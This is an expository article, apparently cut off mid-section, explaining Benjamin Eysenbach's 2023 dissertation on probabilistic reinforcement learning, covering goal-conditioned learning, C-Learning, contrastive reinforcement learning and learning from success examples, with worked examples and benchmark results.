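# Benjamin Eysenbach's dissertation on probabilistic reinforcement learning

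## What the dissertation argues and how it is built

*Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* is the doctoral dissertation that the computer scientist Benjamin Eysenbach completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023. It is about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. Such a program usually learns from a score that a person has defined. Eysenbach proposed that the user instead show the program what they want, for example with a picture of the finished task, and that the program work out how to get there by reasoning about probabilities.

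Eysenbach's home page, *Benjamin Eysenbach*, lists Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine as his advisers. He defended the dissertation on June 28, 2023, according to his list of talks, *talks/podcasts*, and *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* (2026) also lists it under 2023. Before the doctorate, he studied mathematics at MIT and worked at Google. He joined the Princeton faculty in September 2023. The account of his argument here is based on a listener's rough notes on the defence, *Ben Eysenbach Thesis Defense*, on Eysenbach's own pages, and on the papers behind the dissertation.

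### Basic concepts

*Ben Eysenbach, an expert in reinforcement learning, joins the faculty* (Schwarz, 2024), a Princeton news article, illustrates the idea with a robot that has to set a dining table. The robot is the agent. Its state is its situation at one moment, including what its camera shows, where its arm is, and whether it holds a fork. An action is what it does next, such as closing the gripper. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which the agent passes its state to the policy, the policy returns an action, and the environment responds.

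A reward function is a hand-written score for each state or action. For the table it might give one point for every plate in its place and take away ten for every broken glass. The usual aim, in the wording of OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, is to optimise "expected cumulative future discounted rewards", which in symbols is

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards, and small changes in it matter a good deal. Suppose the robot makes ten decisions a second and needs three minutes for the table, or 1,800 decisions. With γ = 0.99, a point at the end counts about one seventy-millionth as much as a point at the start. With γ =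 0.999, it counts about a sixth as much.

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent has one policy that takes a goal state as input and chooses actions to reach it. Researchers write this policy as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. If the robot's owner swaps the photograph of the set table for one of a cleared table, the same policy should clear the table without anyone having to write a new score or train a new policy.

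Self-supervised reinforcement learning is the wider family of methods, which the tutorial slides *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, 2025) define as learning from experience without labels, where a label is either a reward or the correct action. The training signal comes from the experience itself. For example, a recording of a robot at work shows which states followed which actions, even if nobody has marked any of them as good. The agent can still have rewards in the technical sense, but it generates them itself, as *RLDM 2025 Tutorial on Self-Supervised RL* (Eysenbach, 2025) describes, so no person has to write them.

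Such an agent can also pick its own goals for practice. Eysenbach described one way to do this in *Ben Eysenbach, CMU* (2023), an Imbue podcast interview from three months before the defence. He suggested treating every state the agent has seen as a point on a globe, turning the globe until a bare region comes into view, "down near Antarctica", and telling the goal-conditioned policy to go there.

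### The problem of limited feedback

Reinforcement learning is widely applicable because it requires only a score and a world to act in. In the abstract of a March 2023 talk, Princeton University's *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Eysenbach attributed the field's difficulty to the same minimal requirements, which give the agent only limited feedback from which to learn good actions. The listener at the defence noted three problems that this causes.

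Feedback comes late. If the robot earns its one point only when the table is finished, it has to work out which of its 1,800 decisions were responsible for the result. It may fail to earn the point because it dropped a fork in the first minute.

The agent also receives little feedback compared with what it perceives. A small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, so over three minutes the robot takes in some 88 million numbers and receives one number as feedback. From that one number it must learn both to recognise a table and to set it. A method that draws its training signal from the images themselves has far more information to learn from.

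Finally, rewards are hard to specify and hard to measure, which are separate problems. Someone may know that a plate in its place should earn a point but have no way to tell the robot when that has happened. In a simulation, the program can read off the position of every plate, but in a kitchen somebody has to build a system that recognises plates before the reward function can return a number.

Other researchers have made the same complaint. *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, a 2021 paper by Eysenbach and both his advisers, says in its abstract that writing reward functions is laborious and takes considerable technical expertise. In *Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse*, another dissertation that Levine advised, Pong described such manual engineering as a primary bottleneck. These researchers had alternatives to offer and belong to one circle of collaborators, so their views are better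 read as experienced testimony than as a measurement of the burden. The complaint does not extend to chess and Go, where Schwarz notes that reinforcement learning frequently beats human players, because the rules of those games supply the score. The case for doing without a reward function rests on tasks like those of a household robot, which have no such rules.

The listener recorded nothing about safety. The remark in the notes that comes closest to the subject of misspecified rewards is about rewards that are hard to specify and measure, and it concerns the difficulty of the work. The Hertz Foundation, one of Eysenbach's funders, says in its profile *Benjamin Eysenbach, PhD* that he planned to design "safe machine learning algorithms" after the doctorate.

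### The argument in four premises

The argument can be set out as follows.

1. Reward functions are hard to write and hard to measure.
2. Data can define the desired outcome instead: a goal state, or several examples of success.
3. An agent can learn from experience how probable that outcome is after each action it might take.
4. From these probabilities the agent can infer a policy and, where the outcome is far off, a plan.

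The second premise is not enough on its own. Suppose the robot gets one point when its camera image matches the photograph and zero otherwise. It would never earn the point, because no two photographs of a table agree in every pixel. The user could allow near matches, but would then have to define what counts as near, which means writing a reward function again. Comparing pixels would not work, because a change in the daylight alters more pixels than a missing fork does.

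The third premise matters so much because, if the agent can learn for itself how probable the desired state is after a given action, nobody has to write down a measure of closeness. An action is good to the extent that it makes the set table likely. Two methods from Eysenbach's papers, C-Learning and contrastive reinforcement learning, estimate such probabilities for goal states. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* derives an algorithm that maximises the future probability of the user's success examples. Its abstract contrasts this method with earlier two-stage methods, which first learned a reward function from the examples and then used it to train an agent.

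The fourth premise turns the question round. Instead of asking what will happen if the robot takes an action, one supposes that the table does end up set and asks which action the robot probably took. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

p(a | s, success) ∝ p(success | s, a) × p(a | s)

The last factor is the robot's current policy, and the one before it is the probability from the third premise. Suppose the robot reaches for the left stack of plates 80% of the time and the right stack 20% of the time. It finishes the table in 10% of the attempts that begin on the left and 60% of those that begin on the right. The products are 0.08 and 0.12, so 40% of the successful attempts began on the left and 60% on the right. If the robot adopts these percentages as its new policy, it will succeed more often than before.

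The robot will not do as well as it could, because its old habits still count in the calculation. It goes left two times in five even though the right stack is six times as promising. Inferring what a successful agent would probably have done is therefore not the same as choosing the action that makes success most probable. Eysenbach was well aware of this, and one of his 2022 papers is titled *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. In the podcast he spoke of treating reinforcement learning as "predicting probabilities and as maximizing probabilities", and the argument needs both. The robot has to predict how each action will turn out and then favour the best one more strongly than Bayes' rule alone would.

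The fourth premise is also the least specific to Eysenbach. Control as inference, the family of methods that derive a policy by reasoning about actions given that the task succeeds, was well established by 2023. Brian Ziebart's work on maximum causal entropy, an important root of these methods, was itself a Carnegie Mellon dissertation, from 2010. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) also aimed to infer the actions that lead to a desired outcome, and its derivation yields a dense reward signal in place of the crude rewards that goal-reaching agents often use. The dissertation contributes more by combining the premises, so that a single calculation includes both the data that define the task and the experience used to estimate the probabilities.

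On the page for *(COS 597R) Inference in Action*, a course he taught at Princeton that autumn, Eysenbach (2023) observed that reinforcement learning is usually taught through control theory and stochastic optimisation. He expected that treating it as probabilistic inference would let researchers build new methods from techniques in other areas of machine learning, such as self-supervised learning. In the podcast he drew the same connection to language models, which learn by maximising the probability of the next token, a small piece of text. He thought the two sets of tools were much more alike than they look.

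### The three parts of the defence

The listener noted a summary of the thesis, "A foundation for self-supervised RL", and a three-part outline: skills, planning, and robustness and generalisation. Skills meant using data to define desired outcomes, and planning meant inferring how to reach them, so they correspond to the two halves of the dissertation's subtitle.

A skill here is what a goal-conditioned policy can do when given a goal. Eysenbach concludes from this part that users specify outcomes with data, that an agent can learn its policy from either new interaction or existing recordings, that the approach has strong theoretical ties to reward maximisation, and that learning to represent the world serves the same purpose as learning to act in it. The last conclusion directly addresses the problem of sparse feedback. The robot need not learn to see tables from its single point of feedback,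 because it already learns what to look at by predicting which states follow which actions.

Eysenbach added planning because skills alone were not enough. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the listener wrote, fails on long-horizon tasks, which need many steps. A planning algorithm handles long routes well, but it needs a map of discrete places and the distances between them, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. Eysenbach proposed building this map from the skills, using images the robot has seen as the places and the learned policy's estimates as the distances. The robot could then aim for an open cupboard and a stack of plates on the counter before aiming for the set table. According to the notes, this search, too, can be interpreted as probabilistic inference.

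The notes contain only a heading for the part on robustness and generalisation. They also do not give the titles of the papers behind any part, so the table below lists papers from Eysenbach's home page, matched to the parts by subject. ICLR and NeurIPS are two of the main conferences in machine learning.

| Part of the defence | Paper | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | *C-Learning* | ICLR 2021 |
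| Skills | *Replacing Rewards with Examples* | NeurIPS 2021 |
| Skills | *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* | NeurIPS 2022 |
| Planning | *Search on the Replay Buffer* | NeurIPS 2019 |
| Robustness and generalisation | *Robust Predictable Control* | NeurIPS 2021 |
| Robustness and generalisation | *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* | ICLR 2022 |

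Eysenbach is the first author of all six papers, and Levine is a co-author of each. The argument does not follow the order of the research, since the planning paper appeared two years before the first paper on skills. Several other papers from his doctoral years, such as *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* and *Mismatched No More*, fit the general theme but do not clearly belong to any one part.

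For future work, Eysenbach named skills for following sequences of language instructions, skills that call on other skills, and a view of reinforcement learning as a generative model, the kind of model that produces text or images. His interest in language relates to the second premise. In the podcast, he had wondered whether a user might describe a task in words, so that a robot's owner would not have to set the table once and photograph it.

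## Reaching a goal as a probability that can be learned

An agent that receives a goal state instead of a reward function has to estimate how likely each action is to lead to that goal. Because this probability depends on the time considered, Eysenbach's papers define it using the discounted future-state distribution, which gives the probability that the agent will be in each state at a randomly chosen future time, with nearer times more likely to be chosen.

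### The discounted future-state distribution

Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, and then follows its policy. Let P₁(g) be the probability that it is in the goal state g one step later, P₂(g) the probability that it is there two steps later, and so on. The distribution assigns to g the probability

p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P₁(g) + γP₂(g) + γ²P₃(g) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. If a clock stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, then p(g | s, a) is the chance that the agent is in g when the clock stops. The clock runs for ten steps on average with γ = 0.9 and a hundred with γ = 0.99.

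The same number is also a value function, meaning the expected sum of discounted rewards that follow an action. Here the reward at each step is 1 − γ times the probability that the next state is g. The first step contributes (1 − γ)P₁(g), the second, discounted once, contributes γ(1 − γ)P₂(g), and the whole sum is the formula above. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved this equivalence in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They used the reward only for the analysis, so nobody has to write it down or compute it for the agent.

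As with the photograph of the table, requiring an exact match is a problem when states vary continuously, as joint angles do, because the chance of reaching any exact state is usually zero. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) avoids this problem by estimating a probability density, which can be high or low at a point even though the probability of that exact point is zero.

A robot that has to carry a plate to a table illustrates what the formula rewards. The "safe" action takes it around a rug and always gets it to the table in three steps. The "quick" action takes it across the rug in one step, which works with probability 0.85. Otherwise, its wheels catch and it stays stuck permanently. Once the robot reaches the table, it stays there.

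| Action | Formula | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | γ² | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Quick | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With γ = 0.9, there is a 19% chance that the clock stops before the safe robot arrives, which is higher than the 15% risk of getting stuck. With γ = 0.99, that chance falls to 2%, so the safe action is better. The preferred action changes at γ ≈ 0.92, the square root of 0.85. A photograph of the goal therefore does not fully define the task, because someone also has to choose γ, which determines how much risk a faster arrival is worth.

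### C-Learning

Estimating a density over camera images directly is hard. C-Learning replaces this with an easier problem, which is to tell real futures from random states. In its simplest form, training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a state and action from the recorded experience.
2. Draw a random delay from the stopping clock, and label the state that followed after that delay "future".
3. Draw another state at random from all the recordings, and label it "random".
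4. Adjust a classifier so that it gives the first state a high probability of being a future and the second a low one.

If C is the output of a perfect classifier for some goal g, its odds have a simple meaning:

C / (1 − C) = p(g | s, a) / p(g)

Here p(g) is how common g is in the recordings overall. Suppose the plate is at the table in a fifth of all recorded states. At γ = 0.9 the odds are 0.85 / 0.2 = 4.25 for the quick action and 0.81 / 0.2 = 4.05 for the safe one. Since p(g) is the same for both actions, the agent can compare them without knowing p(g)'s value.

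This simple version works only for the policy that made the recordings. If the policy changes, the recorded futures are out of date. To use old data, Eysenbach and colleagues relied on a recursion:

p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) × P₁(g) + γ × average of p(g | s′, a′)

In this equation, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the new policy would take there. On the safe route, the three actions leading to the table have the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1, in that order. Each value is 0.9 times the next.

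The classifier learns from this equation with three kinds of examples. The actual next state counts as a future, with weight 1 − γ. A random state counts as random, with weight 1. The same random state also counts as a future, with weight γw, where w is the classifier's own odds for that state one step later. Using the classifier's own odds in this way makes the method recursive classification. Training requires only single steps from the recordings, so they need not contain complete trajectories from the new policy. The paper proves that the method converges to the best policy when the states and actions fit in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

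The derivation also led to a prediction about an older technique, hindsight relabelling. If a robot aimed for the table but ended up at the sink, the recording still shows a way to reach the sink, so the training program can relabel it with the sink as its goal. Q-learning, the standard method for learning the values of actions from estimates at the next step, often uses this technique. Researchers had to tune by trial and error what share of the new goals should be random states rather than states that actually came next.

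C-Learning implies that the share of random goals should be (1 + γ)/2, or 95% when γ = 0.9, because its training objective gives next states weight 1 − γ and random states weight 1 + γw, where w averages 1 over random states. In a small simulated world with continuous positions, the best share for Q-learning almost exactly matched this prediction, and shares far from the best one gave forecasts worse than a uniform guess. C-Learning was more accurate than Q-learning at its best setting. In a simulated maze, a good choice of share halved the final distance to the goal, and the formula again gave a good estimate of the best share. Two small environments are weak evidence for a general rule, but the formula came from the theory before the test and had no free parameter to fit.

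The experiments also confirmed that Q-learning's forecasts are not proper probabilities, since they added up to less than one. In simulation, C-Learning matched the best earlier methods on the simpler robot tasks and clearly beat them at moving objects with a robot arm. Eysenbach and his co-authors used a hybrid of the recursive and simple versions for two of the arm tasks.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

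The 2022 paper on contrastive learning dropped the recursion and changed the form of the classifier. Contrastive learning was already a common way to learn representations of images and text by learning to distinguish pairs that belong together from pairs that do not. In contrastive reinforcement learning, a state and action belong with a state that came later in the same trajectory.

Two neural networks, the encoders, turn these inputs into lists of numbers. One produces φ(s, a) from the state and action, and the other produces ψ(g) from the goal. The critic multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which is their inner product:

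f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

Training maximises

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where g⁺ is a real future state, g⁻ is a random one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The inner product makes this cheap. From 100 pairs of a state-action and its future, the program computes 200 lists of numbers and can then compare every state-action with every future, which yields 100 matching and 9,900 non-matching pairs. A second part of the program trains the policy to choose actions with a high f for the commanded goal.

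Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the best possible critic equals the logarithm of p(g | s, a) / p(g). In the plate example with γ = 0.9, it would be 1.45 for the quick action and 1.40 for the safe one. The representation and the value function are therefore the same object, and the agent needs no separate training to learn a representation.

The guarantee about the policy is weaker. The paper shows that one round of training yields a policy at most 2γε/(1 − γ) worse than the old one. The proof requires a table of states and actions, a perfect critic, and a filter that discards a trajectory if the agent would have behaved too differently when aiming for the state it actually reached. ε sets how much difference the filter tolerates. With γ = 0.99 the error term is 198ε, while the value cannot exceed 1 in a table of states, so the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.005. The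 filter could also hurt performance in practice, and the main experiments left it out, so the theorem explains why the method might work but does not cover those experiments.

In those experiments, simulated robot arms had to reach a point, push an object, or move an object from one bin to another, and a point and a four-legged "ant" had to complete navigation tasks. The three baselines were an actor-critic method with hindsight relabelling, a method that copies relabelled trajectories, and a model that estimates the density of future states directly. When the agent received positions and angles, only contrastive learning solved the bin task, and it also did best on both pushing tasks. The density model did best on the ant maze, where the goal was just two coordinates. From camera images, no baseline made progress on the bin task or the harder pushing task, while the contrastive agent succeeded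 in some attempts. When the camera moved with the robot's hand and the object was sometimes out of view, success on that pushing task fell from 75% to about 35%.

The method also beat agents that used extra techniques for images, such as data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each picture. This result bears on the complaint that rewards carry too little information for an agent to learn to interpret images.

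In offline learning, the agent has only fixed recordings and cannot try anything new. For this setting, the contrastive method used an extra term to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. It beat all baselines on five of six ant-maze datasets. On the two datasets from the largest maze, it scored 48.6 and 54.1, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL, a strong method that learns values recursively. However, IQL did not relabel goals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the contrastive critic.

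### Why copying successes is not enough

A simpler approach uses no critic. The agent finds recorded trajectories that reached the goal and imitates their actions. How the agent tended to act when those trajectories were recorded still influences the policy it learns.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot with the plate has so far tossed a coin to choose between its two actions. By Bayes' rule, the share of its successes that began with the quick action is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.81), or about 51%. An agent that copies those successes will choose the quick action 51% of the time, which raises the overall value from 0.83 to only 0.8305. An agent that maximises the probability of success will choose it every time and get 0.85. If the robot kept collecting new data and copying its successes, it would need 96 rounds to choose the quick action 99% of the time.

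*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%. If the initial policy chooses between them by coin toss, imitation closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. The paper notes that this failure is at least easy to see, because the policy hardly changes.

When an agent has several goals, copying its past successes can make its policy worse. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) splits the procedure into two steps. The first pools the actions that the agent took while pursuing all its goals, and the second reweights them by how likely each is to lead to the goal in question. The reweighting always helps, but the pooling can undo what the agent had already learned. If a robot practises clearing the table nine times as often as setting it, most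 of its recorded actions at the cupboard will come from clearing. In one of the paper's examples, a round of copying lowered the reward by 13%, and repeated rounds can keep making a policy worse. More data or a larger network would not help, because the error is in the calculation itself.

The proposed fix divides the copied policy by the pooled one to get a number proportional to the probability of success, then uses that number to reweight the agent's previous policy for the same goal. On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, the median gain was only 3%. The gain was 149% when the researchers skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. Copying is thus reasonable when the data are balanced, as they were in the existing tasks, where it had performed well.

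Contrastive reinforcement learning does not dilute its choice of action in this way, because its policy is trained to choose the action that the critic scores highest. But the critic still pools experience from different goals. It estimates the probability of reaching the goal if the agent takes a given action and then behaves as it did on average in the recordings.

### Distances in random environments

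Many goal-reaching methods estimate how many steps away the goal is and choose the action that minimizes that estimate. In a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Akella (2023) showed that this can go badly wrong when actions have random results.

The plate example has the same problem. Among the recordings that reach the table, the quick action takes one step and the safe action three, so the quick action has the shorter learned distance. This would be true even if crossing the rug worked only once in a hundred attempts, because a robot that gets stuck never reaches the table and is left out of the average. Counting those failures does not help either, since their distance is infinite. Akella proved that the resulting loss can grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

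C-Learning and contrastive reinforcement learning avoid this problem by estimating probabilities, so a failed attempt contributes zero. Where nothing is random, probabilities and distances favor the same action, because an action that always reaches the goal after n steps has the value γⁿ⁻¹, which is highest for the shortest route. Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov co-authored the workshop version of the criticism (Akella, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023). The criticism supports the dissertation's choice of probabilities over distances, but it is more of a problem for planning, which searches over learned distances.

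Akella's own method learns a separate probability for each number of steps, and these need not add up to 1. It beat both C-Learning and contrastive reinforcement learning on all but the easiest tasks tested. According to the thesis, maximising the probability of reaching a goal gives an agent little reason to reach it quickly. With γ = 0.99, arriving after three steps instead of one reduces the value by only 2%.

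*Learning Temporal Distances* (2024), a later paper that Eysenbach co-wrote, derived a usable distance from the probabilities. It takes the features from contrastive learning and subtracts the "distance" from a state to itself, which reflects how likely the agent is to return there. Even in random environments, the result provably obeys the triangle inequality, meaning a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct distance.

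### Later tests of the contrastive critic

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which Eysenbach and Levine coauthored, introduced a harder test of offline goal-reaching, with 85 datasets and five goals per task. The older ant-maze test used a single goal and did not test stitching, which means combining pieces of separate trajectories into a route that no recording contains. The table compares the contrastive method with HIQL and GCIQL, which both learn values recursively. Of these two, only HIQL also chooses intermediate goals.

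| Task (success rate, %) | Contrastive | HIQL | GCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze, long trajectories | 83 | 91 | 34 |
| Large ant maze, short pieces to stitch | 11 | 67 | 7 |
| Ant maze with random teleporters | 53 | 42 | 35 |
| Large ant maze from images | 84 | 53 | 4 |
| Moving one cube with a robot arm | 19 | 15 | 68 |
| Pressing buttons to solve a 3 × 3 puzzle | 3 | 12 | 95 |

The contrastive method performed best of the six methods tested in the ant maze with teleporters, where a lucky jump can make a bad route look good. One would expect this from a critic that estimates probabilities. In a simpler version of the maze, with a moving point instead of an ant, it reached only 24%, while the best method reached 45%.

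It is weak at stitching because of how it trains. Suppose one recording leads from the cupboard to the counter and another from the counter to the table. The critic never receives the cupboard and the table as a matching pair, whereas a recursive method can pass the value of the table back through the counter. The result for GCIQL shows that recursion alone is not enough, and even HIQL scored only 2% when the maze was twice as large. Park and colleagues did not include C-Learning among their six methods, so the benchmark does not show whether recursive classification would have done better.

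One possible remedy is a larger network. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), with Eysenbach as senior author, increased the depth of the contrastive method's networks from the usual 4 layers to 64, and in one maze to 1,024. The agents explored simulated worlds without rewards or demonstrations, and were scored by how many of 1,000 time steps they spent near their goal.

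| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object with an arm (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid walking to a goal | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The deep version beat all the other methods on eight of ten tasks. Extra depth did little or nothing for the standard recursive methods it was compared with. In a maze where the ant first had to walk away from its goal, the shallow critic gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even behind a wall, while the deep critic's scores followed the corridor. The extra depth increased computing time for the walking humanoid from 1.5 to 11 hours.

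Deeper networks could also stitch to some extent. Wang and colleagues trained an ant only on goals up to 3 units away and tested it on goals up to 6 units away. A 4-layer network solved only the nearest test goal, while a 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest. The training objective doesn't require stitching, so the improvement must come from how the larger network generalises.

The gains from deeper networks have not carried over to training on fixed datasets. On two of three OGBench datasets, performance fell sharply as the contrastive networks grew from 4 to 64 layers, and on the third it rose slightly. Poor coverage may be part of the reason. In another experiment, a deep network trained on data collected by a shallow agent did as poorly as a shallow network, because the data covered too little of the environment. An offline agent cannot explore to fill such gaps.

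## Examples of success in place of a reward function

Instead of a reward function, the user supplies success examples, which are states in which the task is complete. For the robot that sets a dining table, the user could collect fifty photographs of properly set tables with different plates and in different rooms. A set of examples allows many arrangements, while a goal state is a single arrangement that the robot has to reproduce. If the user supplies only one example, the problem is the same as reaching a goal state.

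Some tasks do not correspond to a single state. *DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that packs items into a box, where only the position of the items relative to the box matters.

| Form of instruction | What the user supplies for the dining table |
|---|---|
| Success examples | Photographs of various set tables |
| Goal state | One photograph of the exact arrangement to reach |
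| Demonstration | A recording of someone setting the table from start to finish |
| Preference comparison | A judgement about which of two attempts was better |

A learned reward is a model that a program fits to data like these and then maximises as if a person had written it.

Providing success examples takes less skill than giving demonstrations. The user may have two arms and the robot only one, or the user may find pictures on the internet. Eysenbach (2021) writes in *Recursive Classification*, a Google Research blog post, that the user can even be bad at the task, as long as they can pick out the few moments when they succeeded.

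### Predicting success without a reward model

The method in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a policy to maximise the discounted probability of later success:

p(success later | s, a) = sum over all states x of p(x | s, a) × p(success | x)

Here p(x | s, a) is the discounted future-state distribution, and p(success | x) is the probability that state x counts as a solution. The agent does not know p(success | x) because the user has supplied only examples.

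RCE trains a classifier C whose odds equal the probability of later success:

C / (1 − C) = p(success later | s, a)

The recordings do not show which actions led to success, so RCE uses a recursion like C-Learning's to construct its own labels from two kinds of data:

1. A success example, paired with an action from the current policy, gets the label 1 and the weight 1 − γ.
2. A recorded step from s to s′ gets the label γw/(1 + γw) and the weight 1 + γw, where w is the classifier's own odds at s′.

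Suppose γ = 0.9 and the odds at the next state are 0.5. The label is then 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31. An output of 0.31 corresponds to odds of about 0.45, which is 0.9 times the odds at the next state. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest classifier output, C.

Eysenbach and his advisers proved that, when the states fit in a table, RCE's expected updates match those of standard value learning with the reward (1 − γ) × p(success | s). RCE has no reward model and never computes this reward, but the equivalence gives it the usual guarantee of convergence.

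RCE is more practical than a two-stage method, in which errors in the learned reward carry over to the policy and the user has to decide how often to update the reward model and how strongly to regularise it. It can be implemented by changing a few lines of an existing Q-learning program.

### The experiments

The main experiments used seven simulated tasks, with 200 success examples for each. A robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, close a box, and move an object between bins, and a robot hand had to open a door and hammer in a nail. Four of the five baselines first learned a reward function. The fifth, SQIL, gave success examples a reward of 1 and all other states 0.

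RCE did best on all seven tasks, and no baseline made any progress on the bin or hammering tasks. SQIL, the strongest baseline, made progress only on the two easiest tasks. A version of C-Learning adapted to success examples scored about 0.07 on the pushing task, compared with 0.2 for RCE.

Three other tasks used camera images. In one, the object changed size in every episode, so the robot could not reproduce any of the examples, but it still learned to reach the object. Only RCE made progress at clearing an object off a table. Every method failed on image versions of the seven main tasks.

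RCE's lead on the bin task is partly due to tuning. RCE normally trains two classifiers and uses the lower of their two estimates, but for this task alone the researchers used the higher one, which substantially improved the result. They also found that the classifier's outputs were poorly calibrated, so they are more useful for ranking actions than as probabilities.

One example was enough for the drawer task, 20 for pushing and 100 for a reaching task. RCE performed poorly when the examples came from all stages of expert demonstrations. This is understandable, because a hand still reaching for the hammer would then count as a success.

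*Contrastive Example-Based Control* (2023) extended the idea to fixed datasets. Its method learns a model of how the world changes instead of a reward function. The method matched or beat two reward-learning baselines, ORIL and PURL, even on datasets with few successful trajectories.

### The earlier two-stage approach

RCE's best-known predecessor is VICE, which Fu, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018). VICE trains a classifier to distinguish the user's success states from the states the agent is currently visiting. It uses the classifier's output as a reward, and alternates between training the classifier and training the agent.

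The alternation matters because an agent can exploit a fixed classifier by finding states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. In VICE, such states become negative examples as soon as the agent visits them. The table shows the agent's final distance from the goal, where lower is better. The true reward was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Success states supplied | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
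|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged ant | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the true reward on two tasks, probably because its learned reward gave the agent some guidance before it reached the goal.

That guidance can also mislead. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) describes a maze in which a standard classifier learns to score every visited state near zero, so the agent can't tell which way to go. If the classifier is smoothed, places just across a wall from the goal score highly, and the agent gets stuck there. The post's solution is a classifier that gives less confident scores in rarely visited areas, and an agent using it solved all the navigation and robot-arm tasks tested. RCE passes its predictions back along recorded steps,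 so in principle it should account for walls, although its neural network can still confuse places that look alike.

### What examples leave open

A collection of successes does not reveal how often the same states occur without success. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

p(success | s) = p(s | success) × p(success) / p(s)

The term p(s | success) is the share of the examples that show state s, and p(s) is how often the user encounters that state. Suppose a user teaches a robot to tidy up by showing it example photographs of toys that have been put away. The toys are on a shelf at eye level in 90% of the photographs and on a shelf near the floor in the other 10%.

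If the person encounters these two states 45% and 5% of the time, the ratios are 0.9/0.45 = 2 and 0.1/0.05 = 2, so both shelves are equally likely to count as tidy. If the person encounters them equally often, the eye-level shelf is nine times as likely to count as tidy. The photographs are identical in both cases, so any algorithm needs a further assumption to tell the cases apart.

RCE normally assumes that the user encounters each state as often as it appears in the agent's recordings. VICE needs a similar assumption, though the VICE paper does not state it. The assumption fails when people and robots have different abilities. If a low-built robot's recordings show the eye-level state 5% of the time and the floor-level state 45%, the ratios become 18 and 0.22. The robot would rate the eye-level shelf as 81 times as likely to be right, even though it can hardly reach that shelf.

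For unknown base rates, *Replacing Rewards with Examples* analyses the worst case, in which an adversary picks the rates that make the agent's policy look least successful. The best policy against this adversary minimises the squared Hellinger distance

H² = sum over all states of ( √p(s | success) − √q(s) )²

where q(s) is the share of its discounted time that the agent spends in s. The distance is zero when the agent's time matches the mix of examples. If the robot could spend all its time in the two tidy states, its best policy would divide that time 90 to 10. Using only the eye-level shelf would secure 90% of the best possible guarantee, and using only the lower shelf 10%. A robust agent therefore tries to cover the examples instead of settling on the easiest one, which also protects it if some examples turn out to be wrong.

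RCE does not optimise this objective directly. In a small navigation task with two groups of success states, it went to the nearer group when trained on fixed data but visited both when it kept collecting new data. The paper's theoretical explanation requires an agent that spends every step in success states, and it does not show that training would produce such an agent. The authors called the result "quite weak".

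Recording failures is another way to fill the gap. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a success or failure label for every finished attempt to learn the probability of eventual success at each moment. It uses the estimate at the next step much as RCE does. The failed attempts supply the missing base rates, at least for the policy that made them. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rewards an agent for staying close to its past successful trajectories and away from its failures. This sped up learning considerably, and it provably leaves the best policy unchanged when the environment has no randomness. Both methods bring back a learned reward and need someone or something to judge every attempt.

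### The case for data and its objections

Eysenbach's case for examples starts from the premise that people can recognise success, such as a clean room or a sufficiently shut door, more easily than they can score it. For the hammering task, earlier researchers had written a reward with separate terms for the distance from hand to hammer, the distance from hammer to nail, and whether the nail was in.

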